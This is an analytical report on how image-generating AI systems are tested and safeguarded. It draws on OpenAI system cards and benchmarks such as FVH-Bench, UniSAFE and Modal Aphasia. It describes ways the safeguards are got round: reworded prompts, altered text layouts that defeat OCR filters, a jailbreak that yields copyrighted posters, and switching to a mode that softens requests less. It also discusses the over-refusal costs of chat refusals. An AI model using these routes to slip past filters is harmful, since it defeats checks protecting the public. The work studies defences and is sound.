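OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 pictures that fell into the risk category. It reports that recall (the share of harmful pictures the monitor catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) were comparable to those of its text systems, but gives neither number. Precision can't be measured on harmful pictures alone, because there are no harmless ones to flag by mistake, so either some of the 772 were harmless or the precision figure came from other data. The test is some evidence that putting dangerous text in a picture doesn't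 help it evade this monitor, but an outsider can't tell how much goes undetected in either form.

OpenAI changed its method for Images 2.5 in September 2026. It had the image model answer tests it already used for language models in a picture, which had to show a "scratchpad" of reasoning and a final answer. Graders scored only the final answer, using the same criteria as in the text version. Neither variant of the model, Sunburst or Flare, crossed the High threshold for biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the stricter biological safeguards.

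This doesn't mean that Images 2.5 is worse at biology than its predecessor. The expert had assessed whether a given infographic might help a novice. The newer tests measure whether the model can answer enough hard questions to pass a threshold, and a model could fail them and still draw one dangerous chart. The model may also have lost marks because it had to draw its answers, if misspelt or garbled ones counted as wrong. But the new method is easier to repeat and compare across models, and it includes cybersecurity, which OpenAI had set aside in April. OpenAI did not publish the scores, which would have made the results more informative.

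### Forged papers, receipts and news

A forged document, unlike instructions, does harm when somebody believes that a bank or a government issued it. Its text can be as ordinary as a name, a date and an amount. UnifiedAttack's queries about false evidence involve this kind of harm too.

The most thorough recent test, and in some ways a successor to ToxicBench, comes from Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*. The initials stand for functional visual harm, meaning harm from what a picture enables, as opposed to what it depicts. The researchers distinguish five functions:

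- helping somebody carry out a harmful act
- fabricating evidence, credentials or records
- imitating a digital interface, such as a login page
- borrowing the authority of an institution or profession
- packaging harmful content so that it persuades

Language-model agents drafted 750 requests across these functions and ten areas of risk, from financial fraud to disinformation. Automated and human review cut these to 669, and at least four of five human reviewers approved each remaining request. Eleven generators then received all 669 requests. Three language models scored the pictures from 1 to 5, both on how fully they achieved the harmful aim and on how usable they were. The table shows results for the American models.

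| Model | Refused | Harm score above 4 | Mean usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.4% | 94.6% | 4.20 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 3.6% | 91.7% | 4.14 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.1% | 78.6% | 4.18 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.5% | 85.6% | 4.06 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.0% | 62.5% | 3.84 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 2.8% | 70.6% | 3.91 |
| Nano Banana (original) | 2.7% | 24.8% | 3.67 |

Across all eleven, the refusal rate averaged 2.45 percent. The TYPO study would suggest a much higher rate, since GPT-Image-2 never produced a sufficiently harmful picture from its plain requests. The most likely reason for the difference is the wording. AdvBench requests are blunt, whereas the agents that wrote FVH-Bench chose a framing for each request and specified the document's content and layout in detail, so many may have read like ordinary design briefs.

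Five human raters compared 100 pictures with text versions of the same material and found the pictures better suited to the harmful purpose for all five functions. The gap was largest for fabricated evidence and imitated interfaces, as one would expect, since a receipt with a logo and a total is more likely to convince someone that a shop issued it than a plain-text list of purchases.

Zhu and colleagues also found that models which followed requests more faithfully caused more functional harm, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the eleven models. This correlation is less striking than it seems, because a picture that closely follows a harmful request will almost inevitably score as harmful, and the same three judges gave both scores.

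Fabricated evidence had the lowest usability of the five functions, at 3.57. Forged identity papers and credentials scored 3.55, and false financial records, which include the kind of document used in expense fraud, scored 3.64. A judge rated how useful the pictures looked, but nobody tested whether an accounts department would accept a receipt or a bank would accept an identity card.

In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested several publicly available families of image generators, including Nano Banana, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They could imitate the look of an identity document but not its structure or the features that forensic examiners check. He concludes that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries that would pass a forensic examination.

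His conclusion is reasonable for a border post or a bank with proper equipment, but less comforting for a landlord who accepts a photo of a passport by e-mail, or for anyone who only glances at a picture on a phone. Forgers have apparently already used imperfect copies. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, cites a report on a campaign that used AI-made military identity cards and was attributed to the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky.

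False news pictures face even less scrutiny, because readers have no official sample to compare them with. CORRECTIV's test showed that an assistant may refuse to write a false story but still illustrate it.

Some researchers are working on recognising such pictures after they have left the chat. *TextRich* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting text-heavy pictures from GPT-Image-2, and *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) introduces a dataset of AI-generated documents for the same purpose. OpenAI marks its pictures with metadata about their origin and, since Images 2.5, with Google DeepMind's invisible SynthID watermark. These marks could be quite useful to an accounts department that checks for them, but they identify a picture's origin and not its purpose, so a forged invoice carries the same marks as the bakery's poster.

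### Reading the text back out of the picture

Kumar and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to recognise the text in the finished picture and pass it to a text filter. If the filter flags the text, the system blocks the picture or blurs the words. Companies already have good text filters, and recognising printed letters is an old and cheap technology.

Extracting the text with OCR and then checking it works fairly well on plain layouts. This method caught 91 percent of offensive words drawn by FLUX. In the TYPO study, a similar combination of OCR and the safety classifier Llama Guard missed only 9 percent of harmful pictures from GPT-Image-2 when the text appeared in a standard form. It missed up to 81 percent when Xie and colleagues altered the layout in ways that people could still read. These misses occurred because the OCR software failed to read the text. A multimodal model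 that can read unusual layouts might do considerably better, but the researchers did not test one as a defence.

Extracting text more accurately can't solve the problem when the harm comes from the words and the picture together. Even a perfect extraction tool would only return "Delicious in soup" from the mushroom picture, and any sensible text filter would approve it. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which means a disease on a hospital sign but can be a sexual slur beside people of a particular ethnicity. Blocking the phrase everywhere would also block public health posters.

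A check therefore has to assess the words and the picture together, and preferably take into account what the result is for. Zhu and colleagues compared several kinds of check on 500 harmful pictures from FVH-Bench and 200 harmless ones of the same types. Five dedicated safety detectors that received only the picture caught between 1.6 and 44.0 percent of the harmful ones. Giving Llama Guard 4 the user's request along with the picture raised the share it caught from 14.6 to 43.0 percent.

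General models did better than the specialists. GPT-5.4, given only the picture and a general safety policy, caught 62.6 percent. The researchers then had it check each of the five functions separately. For each one, it decided whether the picture contained relevant content, whether that content was substantively harmful and whether the visual presentation supported the harm. It also looked for context that made the picture harmless. With these checks, its recall rose to 90.8 percent. Recall for Qwen3-VL, a much smaller open model, rose from 49.8 to 80.4 percent. The checks required an average of only 1.57 model calls per picture, instead of one.

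The improvement resembles that of Think-Twice Prompting, where a model also stopped more forbidden pictures once it had to answer the right question. But the same team wrote the five functions, the requests and the detector, so the detector had an advantage it wouldn't have on unfamiliar material, and no one tried to fool it. It raised no false alarms on the 200 harmless pictures, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. People make four billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, so that rate would mean four million wrongly blocked pictures a week.

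OpenAI's multimodal monitor should be able to judge words and picture together in this way. The company's system cards for GPT-4o, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 cover illicit instructions and biological risk, but they give no separate results for forged documents or for harmless words that become harmful on a particular picture. Even an ideal monitor couldn't tell whether a receipt was meant as a film prop or for a false expense claim if both uses called for the same receipt.

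## Does the assistant's safety training for text decide what it draws?

In the TYPO study, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image complied with harmful requests for a picture of a text far more often than with harmful requests for the text itself. Users who have seen the assistant refuse to write a threat may assume that it will also refuse to draw one.

A chat model learns to decline during post-training, and that training could affect a picture in three ways:

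- The chat model refuses to start image generation.
- The chat model starts it but asks the generator for something milder than the user wanted.
- The training changes the image generator itself, so that it is less likely to draw a forbidden scene even when the request reaches it unchanged.

An assistant can have any of these safeguards without the others. Refusing a request or sending the generator a milder one helps only if the chat model recognises the problem. If an attacker deceives the chat model, both fail, and only a separate check or a generator that tends to avoid forbidden scenes can prevent the picture.

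### Refusing to start

For the March 2025 release of GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI compared the system with and without the chat model's refusals, both across all subjects and for violent pictures alone. It used three kinds of test material. The first came from vetted outside testers who had attacked the system with their own jailbreaks, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into a repeatable test. The second was thousands of artificial conversations, some with uploaded images, that OpenAI generated to probe each part of its policy. The third was text prompts that reflected real use.

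| Test material | Safeguards | Avoided violations | Accepted allowed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | Checks only | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Human testers | Checks and chat refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Automated | Checks only | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Automated | Checks and chat refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Real-world prompts | Checks only | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Real-world prompts | Checks and chat refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

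On the human testers' conversations, the violation rate fell from 4.5 to 2.9 percent. As a share of the violations that the other checks had let through, the refusals removed

(4.5 − 2.9) / 4.5 ≈ 36%

or slightly more than a third. On the automated conversations they removed about a fifth, and on the real-world prompts only about 4 percent.

The share of allowed requests that the system wrongly refused rose considerably, from 5.9 to 14.4 percent on the human testers' conversations and from 10.1 to 17.0 percent on the automated ones. On the real-world prompts, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.7 percent.

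These figures show only what the chat model's refusals added to the other checks. The model may also have refused many forbidden requests that a later check would have stopped anyway, and the comparison leaves those out. This is the right way to count when judging the product, but it understates how often the chat model can recognise a forbidden request.

The refusals probably helped most on the material from human testers because the testers used whole conversations to get around the safeguards, and the chat model could consider every message. With a single text prompt, the model has little more information than a filter does. OpenAI did not break the results down by conversation length, so this explanation is a guess.

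The real-world prompts also have the worst safety score in the table, even though one would expect deliberate attacks to produce more violations than prompts based on ordinary use. OpenAI drew the examples from across its safety categories, so they were presumably more sensitive than typical requests, and the score doesn't mean that 7 percent of ordinary pictures broke the rules. Many of the violations may have been borderline pictures that neither the filters nor the chat model would have blocked.

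The test leaves some doubt about whether training on *text* caused the refusals. OpenAI attributes them to the chat model's "post-training safety measures", which may well have included examples of picture requests. OpenAI added at least one refusal specifically for pictures, for users who ask for an image in the style of a living artist, and it is unlikely to have come from training on dangerous writing. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it switched the refusals off. If it bypassed the chat model completely, the comparison also includes any effect of the chat model's rewriting.

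The chat model's training did stop the assistant from producing some images in 2025, but OpenAI's figures don't show whether a chat model trained only on what it should write would have stopped as many.

### A different component refuses in 2026

In OpenAI's published account, the first layer to refuse image requests was the chat model in 2025, safety classifiers in April 2026, and policy checks by a language model in September 2026. The September card for Images 2.5, where OpenAI also mentions "special-purpose safety prompts", suggests that the language model receives the image policy as written instructions, much as GPT-4 received its rules for DALL·E 3. Neither 2026 card lists refusals by the chat model as a layer of protection.

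The chat model can presumably still decline. ChatGPT offered the Brennan Center a joke version, which seems more like a chat model's response than a filter's. But OpenAI no longer relies on chat refusals in its published description of the safeguards, and it has not repeated the comparison with and without them for any later version.

OpenAI gives no reason for the change, but its 2025 figures suggest one. On the human testers' conversations, the chat refusals raised safety by 1.6 percentage points but increased wrongly refused requests by 8.5 points. A dedicated check might strike a better balance, because its developers can train or instruct it on the image policy alone. It also works the same way whichever program calls the generator. That would be convenient for OpenAI, which offers its image models through ChatGPT, Codex and the API, where different language models, or none, may process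 a request before it reaches the generator.

OpenAI's testing for severe risks has changed in the same way. For the 2025 release, OpenAI ran no Preparedness Framework evaluations beyond those it had already done for GPT-4o as a whole. A year later, it had a bioweapons expert examine the generated images. In both respects, the company now treats image generation less as an extension of the chat model and more as a system that needs its own tests and safeguards.

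This weakens the case that text safety training determines what ChatGPT draws. Applying the 2025 "third of violations" figure to the current product would also be a mistake, because the component that produced it may no longer serve the same function.

### Changing the request on the way

An assistant can also avoid producing a forbidden picture by drawing something else. If a user asks for a photograph of a street fight with graphic injuries, a system trained for safe completion might produce a tense scene of two people facing each other, both unhurt. The user gets a picture instead of a refusal, and there is no forbidden image for a later check to detect.

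The best evidence for this comes from the two modes of Images 2.0, an instant mode that draws without reasoning first and a thinking mode. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce pictures that break its policy and gave them to both modes. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. The thinking mode produced so few pictures that broke the policy on the first run that OpenAI repeated prompts to collect enough for its other measurements.

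| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violative pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violative pictures that no check caught | 27 (0.87%) | 58 (0.84%) |

The thinking mode produced violative pictures less than a third as often as the other mode, which OpenAI attributes to safe completion. If both modes use the same image generator, as the card implies, the generator's own training can't explain the difference. The cause must then come before image generation starts, so the comparison is a fairly good test of whether the language model can change what the generator is asked for.

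Comparing the modes would be a better test if they differed only in safe completion. The thinking mode also plans the picture and can search the web, and a longer, more detailed plan might make a picture tamer without any safety training. OpenAI published no result for a thinking model without safe completion. It also refers to a "thinking mode checkpoint" (a saved version of a trained model) but doesn't specify whether it trained any part of the image generator separately for that mode.

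The totals are also slightly puzzling. In the instant mode, 3,112 prompts led to exactly 3,112 pictures. OpenAI seems to have let every request through to the generator and recorded separately whether each check would have stopped it, so we can't tell from the test how often a chat model would have refused. The thinking mode's total, 6,944, is not a multiple of 3,112. OpenAI may have repeated only some of the prompts, or some attempts may have produced no picture or several. None of this could plausibly explain the difference between 22.0 and 6.7 percent, but it makes the exact ratio between the modes uncertain.

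The last row of the table is more surprising, because the share of attempts that ended in a violative picture no check would have caught was almost identical in the two modes. Safe completion seems to have removed mainly the pictures that the checks would have caught anyway. This would happen if the thinking model and the monitor both detect the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones. However, there were only 27 and 58 violative pictures that no check would have caught, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the modes.

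Safe completion is still useful. If an attacker found a reliable way past the checks, the instant mode would expose the user to many more policy-violating pictures than the thinking mode. Honest users also get something they can use instead of an error message. The card doesn't show whether safe completion makes responses to permitted requests worse, because it has no counterpart to the 2025 measure of wrongly refused requests. A model trained to soften dangerous requests may also soften permitted ones, and counting refusals would not detect this.

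The protection also depends on which mode draws the picture. The Brennan Center got its forged document after switching to the instant mode, and someone who wants a forbidden picture has no reason to stay in the mode more likely to change the request.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI published how often prompts written to produce policy-violating pictures led to harmless ones, but it did not report results separately for each mode. The Sunburst version of the model produced a harmless picture for 77.0 percent of these prompts, compared with 75.2 percent for Images 2.0 on the same test. By subject, the rate was 90.4 percent for political content, 87.7 percent for hate and 83.1 percent for violence and gore, but only 10.4 percent for sexual content, where most of the remaining prompts were blocked.

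If the language side softened every kind of request in the same way, the results would be more even. Perhaps OpenAI prefers to block sexual requests outright, or the checks stop them before they can be softened. Many of the political and violent prompts may also have been milder than their designers intended, so that a faithful picture broke no rule. The card doesn't include enough detail to tell which of these applies, so the 77.0 percent can't be used to measure safe completion.

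### Text and pictures compared

Neither refusals nor milder requests show anything about the image generator's own training. One way to test whether safety training for text affects pictures is to give the same system dangerous requests for both. If that training carried over completely, the failure rates should be similar.

UniSAFE, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, tests GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and more than a dozen open models on both image and text output. It contains 6,802 cases across seven tasks, four of which produce a picture and three of which produce text. The researchers started with "unsafe triggers", the smallest elements that make a request break a policy, such as a knife attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded each trigger into a description of a complete picture or an instruction for a text, set in a plausible context. The researchers then turned each description or instruction into a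 separate case for every task with that kind of output. Two experts reviewed each set of cases, and a third decided when they disagreed.

Three language models judged whether each result was harmful. The table gives the average share of harmful results.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from text | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edit of one picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combination of two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% |
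| Four-turn editing | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Text from text | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Text from a picture of words | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Text from a picture and a question | 12.7% | 36.0% |

GPT-5 failed about four times as often when it answered a text prompt with a picture as when it answered with text. The difference was much smaller for Gemini, mostly because its text results were far worse than GPT-5's.

Lee and colleagues also classified refusals as "model-level" if the model declined in words and "system-level" if the request ended in an error or no output. On text tasks, most of GPT-5's refusals were model-level, while most of Gemini's were system-level. On image tasks, every refusal by either product was system-level. The researchers suspect that image generation has additional filters around it.

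This finding is more informative about requests sent through APIs, as in these tests, than about the ChatGPT app. It suggests that the language model's habit of declining had no effect on requests for pictures, but an API call for a picture may leave a model no opportunity to answer in words. The researchers also identified model-level refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" in the first 20 characters of the output. They checked by hand that their list of phrases was complete, but they could find such phrases only where the API returned text. In the ChatGPT app, a chat model might have declined some of the same requests.

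They also found that most of GPT-5's harmless results were refusals rather than harmless pictures or texts. Since all its picture refusals came from the system, GPT-5's advantage over Gemini in pictures probably comes more from filters than from a generator that avoids forbidden scenes.

### Why the gap is hard to interpret

The text and picture tasks use different dangerous requests, so the gap between them is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The picture tasks together draw on 781 targets, and the text tasks on 1,226 different ones. Lee and colleagues emphasise that their tasks share targets, but this is true only within each kind of output. For example, an edit and a combination of two pictures can aim at the same forbidden scene.

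The categories differ too. The text side includes cybersecurity, privacy and financial scams, which the picture side lacks. The picture side includes violations of legal rights, such as the misuse of a logo or a celebrity's likeness. Each category counts equally in the final score, so legal rights make up a seventh of the picture result. A model could be equally cautious with text and pictures and still score differently, because malware is easier for it to recognise than a trademark problem.

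UniSAFE's rules are also stricter than OpenAI's in places. Under them, a picture of a non-graphic assault or of someone brandishing a weapon is a violation, while OpenAI generally allows violence in artistic or fictional contexts. On picture tasks, violence between people was among the areas where the tested models failed most often. Some of GPT-5's failures were therefore probably pictures that OpenAI permits, and those don't show a fault in the model's training.

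The Gemini comparison has a more basic problem, which is that it uses two models. The picture results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) and the text results from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference between them can't show whether safety training carries over from text to pictures within one model. The GPT-5 comparison may have the same problem. The researchers used what they describe as a single API endpoint for both text and pictures, but according to *PC²*, ChatGPT with GPT-5 drew with a separately named model, gpt-image-1.

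The size of GPT-5's gap between text and pictures also depends on the judge. GPT-5 nano, one of the three judges, rated 12.3 percent of GPT-5's text answers to text requests as harmful, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rated only 2.1 percent as harmful. Their ratings for pictures generated from text requests were close, at 28.5 and 27.3 percent. With either judge, GPT-5's pictures were harmful more often than its text answers, but the ratio could be anywhere from about two to thirteen.

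Human annotators rated some of the same results on a scale from 0, for a refusal, to 3, for high risk. When GPT-5 was given text prompts, its pictures averaged 0.92 and its texts 0.63. The three model judges rated the same texts between 0.35 and 0.46, so the human ratings were higher for texts and showed a smaller gap between texts and pictures. The annotators rated Gemini's texts riskier than its pictures, with averages of 1.69 and 1.42. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.962 between human and model ratings, but they calculated it from 20 averages, one for each combination of model and task. Such a correlation can be very high even if the model judges systematically underrate one kind of output.

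The remaining difference for GPT-5 is real, but its size is uncertain. It could be because OpenAI's safety training for text did not carry over fully to pictures. It could just as well be because OpenAI chose to allow more in pictures, or because the two sets of requests were not equally difficult.

The researchers also asked the models to judge their own results. Most of the leading models agreed with the outside judges only about 60 percent of the time, and GPT-5 also scored low. Always giving the more common answer would produce at least 50 percent agreement. A model this poor at recognising its own harmful output is unlikely to avoid it reliably, whatever it has learned about declining requests.

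### Training the shared part of a single model

Safety training for text might affect the images an assistant generates. OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generation as embedded "deep in the architecture" of the model, which lets it use everything the model knows. If that knowledge included what the model has learned not to produce, safety training for text would affect the images directly.

A generator can also avoid forbidden scenes for reasons unrelated to safety training for text. OpenAI uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful material in its training data, and a generator trained on few explicit pictures will probably draw them badly. Developers can also post-train the generator specifically on pictures. In 2025, OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to its post-training material so that pictures would show a wider range of people. When a commercial generator produces a harmless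 picture, nobody outside the company can tell which of these influences was responsible.

A clean test would be to take one model that both writes and draws, train it on text alone to refuse a subject, and then check whether it can still draw that subject. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) did almost exactly this in *Modal Aphasia*, using Janus-Pro, an open autoregressive model.

The researchers started from a mismatch between what models can draw and what they can describe. They asked ChatGPT with GPT-5 to reproduce nine well-known film posters from memory, once as a picture and once as a written description. The pictures failed about 6 percent of the requirements on a detailed checklist, and the descriptions failed 45 percent. They call this modal aphasia, after aphasia, the loss of language that can follow a brain injury.

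They then reproduced the effect under controlled conditions. They trained Janus-Pro and a smaller model called Harmon to draw the portraits of 600 invented people from their names, changing only the language model at the centre of each system. Both models learned to draw the faces accurately, but did little better than guessing when asked in words about a person's hair or eyes, even though everything they had learned in this training was stored in the language model.

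The safety experiment used feet as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject. The team taught Janus-Pro to associate pictures of feet with a rare expression. Then they trained it in text to refuse requests for pictures of feet, including requests with deliberate misspellings, and to agree to other requests. The experiment assumed that the company doing this refusal training did not know about the rare expression.

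The trained models refused 89 percent of the requests that used ordinary words for feet and none of those for harmless subjects. When requests used the rare expression, they refused only 24 percent. Aerni and colleagues also used Janus-Pro's standard drawing mode, which skips the decision whether to draw by inserting the marker that begins a picture. In that mode, the models could still produce recognisable feet. The refusal training had changed which requests the models refused, but it had not reduced their ability to draw feet.

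This is the most direct evidence against the idea that safety training for text shapes the generator, because here text and images come from the same language model, not a separate image model. The result also suggests that rewording a request can be so effective because training tied refusals mainly to certain words, and the model would still draw the same subject when asked in any other way.

Still, the experiment shows only that the weakness can occur under conditions that favour it. Janus-Pro, with seven billion parameters, is small by commercial standards, and the researchers planted the rare expression themselves. They tested one subject with three training runs, and the refusal rates varied a good deal between runs. A company would normally train on many subjects and include pictures as well as text. The models also never refused harmless subjects, so the 24 percent refusal rate means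 that some of the training apparently did spread to an expression it had not covered. Broader training might spread further.

The film posters offer a small parallel in a commercial product. ChatGPT refused to reproduce them because of copyright, so Aerni and colleagues used a jailbreak and got nearly perfect reproductions. Whatever caused the refusal had not affected the generator's ability to draw the posters. However, nine posters and a copyright rule are a narrow basis for conclusions about violence or fraud, and the researchers concede that GPT-5 may call a separate component to draw.

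A broader study suggests that adding image generation to a language model may weaken its safety even in text. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,939 malicious requests to 16 models, including plain language models, models that can also interpret pictures, and unified multimodal models, which both interpret and generate pictures. They found that turning a language model into a unified one did not reliably preserve its original safety training. If a model loses part of that training when it gains the ability to draw, less of it remains to influence the pictures.

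Peng and colleagues also give a structural reason why open unified models rarely refuse to draw. These models generate images through a separate path that gives them little opportunity to decline, much like Janus-Pro's standard mode. Commercial assistants have a chat model and filters in front of that path, so this explanation applies less to them. Still, the closed models in the study lacked adequate safeguards against malicious edits of existing images.

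Some evidence on the other side comes from *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026), which examines whether developers can deliberately transfer safety from a language model to an image generator. A model represents each request as a long list of numbers, and a "safety direction" is a consistent shift in those numbers that moves the request away from harmful content. The paper takes safety directions from language models, including Mistral-7B, and translates them into the internal numbers of several image generators, using only safe examples for the translation.

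In a test using a standard set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the translated directions lowered the rate of unsafe pictures on every generator. A setting controls how strongly the direction acts, and at zero the generator behaves as before. Some translation methods reduced unsafe output less than others but preserved picture quality better.

What a language model has learned about harmful text does appear to have a usable counterpart inside an image generator, even one built by a different team. That is encouraging for developers because it gives them a way to extend text safety to images. But the generators became safer only after the researchers built and applied the translation, so the result gives no reason to assume that the same thing happens automatically when a company adds image generation to a chat model.

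## Is one network that both reads and draws safer than separate ones?

There is good reason to hope that a unified multimodal model will be safer than a separate image generator. A model that can discuss a request might recognise what the user wants and decline to draw it. It can also read pictures, so it could check its own drawings. But each ability might also help an attacker misuse the other. A picture the model has drawn might make its text answers less cautious, and its language skills might turn a vague request into an explicit description for it to draw.

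Open models are best for testing this because researchers can run them without a company's hidden filters. A harmful picture then comes from the model's own behaviour, not from a gap in the checks around it. But these models are less capable than the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and their developers have usually done less safety training.

### How three open models combine the two abilities

Janus-Pro, the model that learned to refuse pictures of feet, uses one language model for everything, but it has separate components for converting the pictures it reads and the pictures it draws into numbers. According to Peng and colleagues, this separation reduces conflicts between the two tasks.

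BAGEL shares less between reading and drawing. *The Plot Twist* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a mixture of experts, in which different kinds of material activate different sets of parameters. Text and image tokens are still in one sequence, so the drawing side can use what the reading side has computed.

Show-o and its successor, Show-o2, generate text autoregressively and pictures by diffusion or flow matching, a related method, according to *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026).

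Models called "unified" therefore differ in how much their reading and drawing sides share. Refusal training that adjusts only BAGEL's text parameters might leave most of its drawing side unchanged. In Janus-Pro, the same training changes the language model that selects the pieces of the picture, but the model could still draw feet afterwards.

### Models that refuse in text but never in pictures

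Open unified models do not seem to refuse harmful requests for pictures just because they can understand them. Peng and colleagues gave 390 such requests to seven of these models, including BAGEL, Janus-Pro and Show-o2, and they refused none. The same models could refuse in writing, and Janus-Pro explicitly declined 39.8 percent of harmful requests for text.

The judge still rated 64 to 76 percent of these seven models' pictures as safe. Since the models never refused, they must have drawn something harmless in those cases, either by avoiding the harmful content or by failing to draw what the user described.

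Lee and colleagues found higher failure rates with UniSAFE, which used different requests and rules. Across twelve open models, the share of harmful pictures from text requests ranged from 42.6 percent for Nexus-GEN to 73.1 percent for Qwen-Image. The researchers used Qwen-Image, which had the worst result, only to generate pictures, and a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL, handled the corresponding text tasks. Among the other models, BAGEL had the highest rate, at 66.8 percent.

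This comparison is evidence against the claim that combining the two abilities makes a model dangerous. It doesn't prove that unified models are safer, because Qwen-Image may have been better at drawing what the requests described.

### Weak models can look safe

A more direct comparison seems at first to favour separate generators. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five unified models, including BAGEL and Janus-Pro, with two versions of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5. They turned off all external filters, had each model draw ten pictures for each of 1,184 harmful prompts, and classified the pictures with an automatic moderation tool.

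The diffusion models produced fewer unsafe pictures than the unified models on all five sets of prompts. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, the tool flagged 28 percent of one diffusion model's pictures and 20 percent of the other's. For the unified models, it flagged from 30 percent of pictures for TokenFlow to 61.3 percent for Janus-Pro.

But many of the diffusion models' "safe" pictures were broken. The researchers selected 50 prompts with complicated, informal language and counted the pictures that were garbled or only displayed the prompt's words. The two Stable Diffusion models produced such pictures 80 and 66 percent of the time, compared with at most 4.5 percent for any unified model. The moderation tool rated 99.4 percent of the broken pictures as safe.

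When the team replaced the harmful words in these prompts with harmless ones, the diffusion models broke down almost as often, at rates of 75.5 and 66.5 percent, so the harmful words were not the main cause. When the researchers translated the long prompts into Chinese, the diffusion models produced no unsafe pictures because they could not interpret the language. The unified model VILA-U still produced unsafe pictures 24.3 percent of the time.

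This explains at least part of the gap, but maybe not all of it. Leng and colleagues measured breakdowns on prompts chosen for their complexity, and Stable Diffusion may break down less often on the long, descriptive set. The models were also trained on different data. The study shows that a model with better language understanding can draw harmful images that a weaker one would get wrong, but a separate generator that understands language equally well might draw them too.

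The same problem affects text results. In UniSAFE, Show-o gave no harmful answers when the request arrived as a picture of words. Its average risk rating was 1.00 on a scale where 0 means a refusal, 1 a harmless response and 2 or 3 a harmful one. With no harmful answers, an average of exactly 1 means that every response was harmless and none was a refusal. Show-o probably couldn't read the words or carry out the request.

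Show-o2 looks much less safe than its predecessor:

| Task | Show-o | Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from text | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| Text from text | 15.5% | 54.1% |
| Text from a picture of words | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Text from a picture and a question | 5.3% | 39.9% |

The developers had changed the base language model from Phi-1.5 to Qwen2.5. Lee and colleagues suspect this caused part of the increase, because the Qwen models they tested had some of the highest failure rates. But Peng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 responded safely to 98.1 percent of their harmful text requests. The two benchmarks use different requests, and UniSAFE's are set in plausible contexts that make the harm harder to spot. Qwen2.5 may be good at refusing blunt requests but also at carrying out disguised ones. If so, Show-o looked safer mainly because it was less capable.

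Lee and colleagues also argue more generally that better models carry more risk. Across four models, they report that scores on a test of understanding correlate with harmful text answers at 0.96, and drawing scores with harmful pictures at 0.53. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the second correlation depends on which tasks are counted. The 0.53 matches the results for pictures made from text alone, but the correlation is about −0.3 when calculated with the averages over all picture tasks, which the researchers print beside the drawing scores.

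### Does learning to draw weaken refusals in text?

Three of the unified models that Peng and colleagues tested started from the same version of Qwen2.5, so comparing them removes one large difference, the base language model. The table shows how often each responded safely to harmful text requests.

| Model | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (the base) | 98.1% |
| Show-o2 | 89.4% |
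| Tar-7B | 66.0% |
| BAGEL | 51.4% |

All three lost some safety, but Show-o2 lost far less than BAGEL. This wide gap suggests that the details of the additional training matter more than the ability to draw. A useful control would have been to give Qwen2.5 a similar amount of new training without image generation, since further training of any kind can weaken a model's learned refusals.

The researchers also measured the probability that each model would begin its answer with a word associated with refusing, using 630 harmful text requests. It was 94 percent for Qwen2.5, 17 percent for Tar-7B and about 0.002 percent for BAGEL. A model that rarely begins with a refusal is unlikely to give one, so this helps explain how the safety training was lost. But the measure is only a rough guide to actual refusals, because the judge classified just 27.3 percent of Qwen2.5's responses as explicit refusals.

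Janus-Pro is weaker evidence than it first appears that learning to draw makes a model less safe. Peng and colleagues contrast its 63.5 percent rate of safe responses with 97.8 percent for DeepSeek-VL-Chat, a related model that reads pictures but can't draw. But Janus-Pro started from a DeepSeek language model without safety training. DeepSeek-VL-Base, which reads pictures and also has no safety training, scored 64.8 percent. Learning to draw therefore seems to have barely reduced Janus-Pro's safety, because there was little safety training to lose.

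### Can a model recognise its own harmful output?

A unified model could in principle look at its own drawing and withhold it. Lee and colleagues' self-awareness score tests part of this ability. For each output y, an outside judge gives a verdict R(y), which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The model that produced the output gives its own verdict S(y). Over N outputs, the score is

SAS = (1/N) × number of outputs for which R(y) = S(y)

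or simply the rate of agreement. The leading models' scores of about 60 percent are even less impressive when a model fails often. The judges rated 66.8 percent of BAGEL's pictures from text as harmful. On that task, a model that called every one of its pictures harmful would score 66.8 percent without recognising anything.

Recognising a harmful request would also have to change what the model does. Lee and colleagues report cases where a model recognised a request as harmful and still produced the harmful output. A developer could use the model's own judgement to block pictures, but this would be an image-layer check and might share the generator's blind spots.

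### Using pictures to weaken text answers

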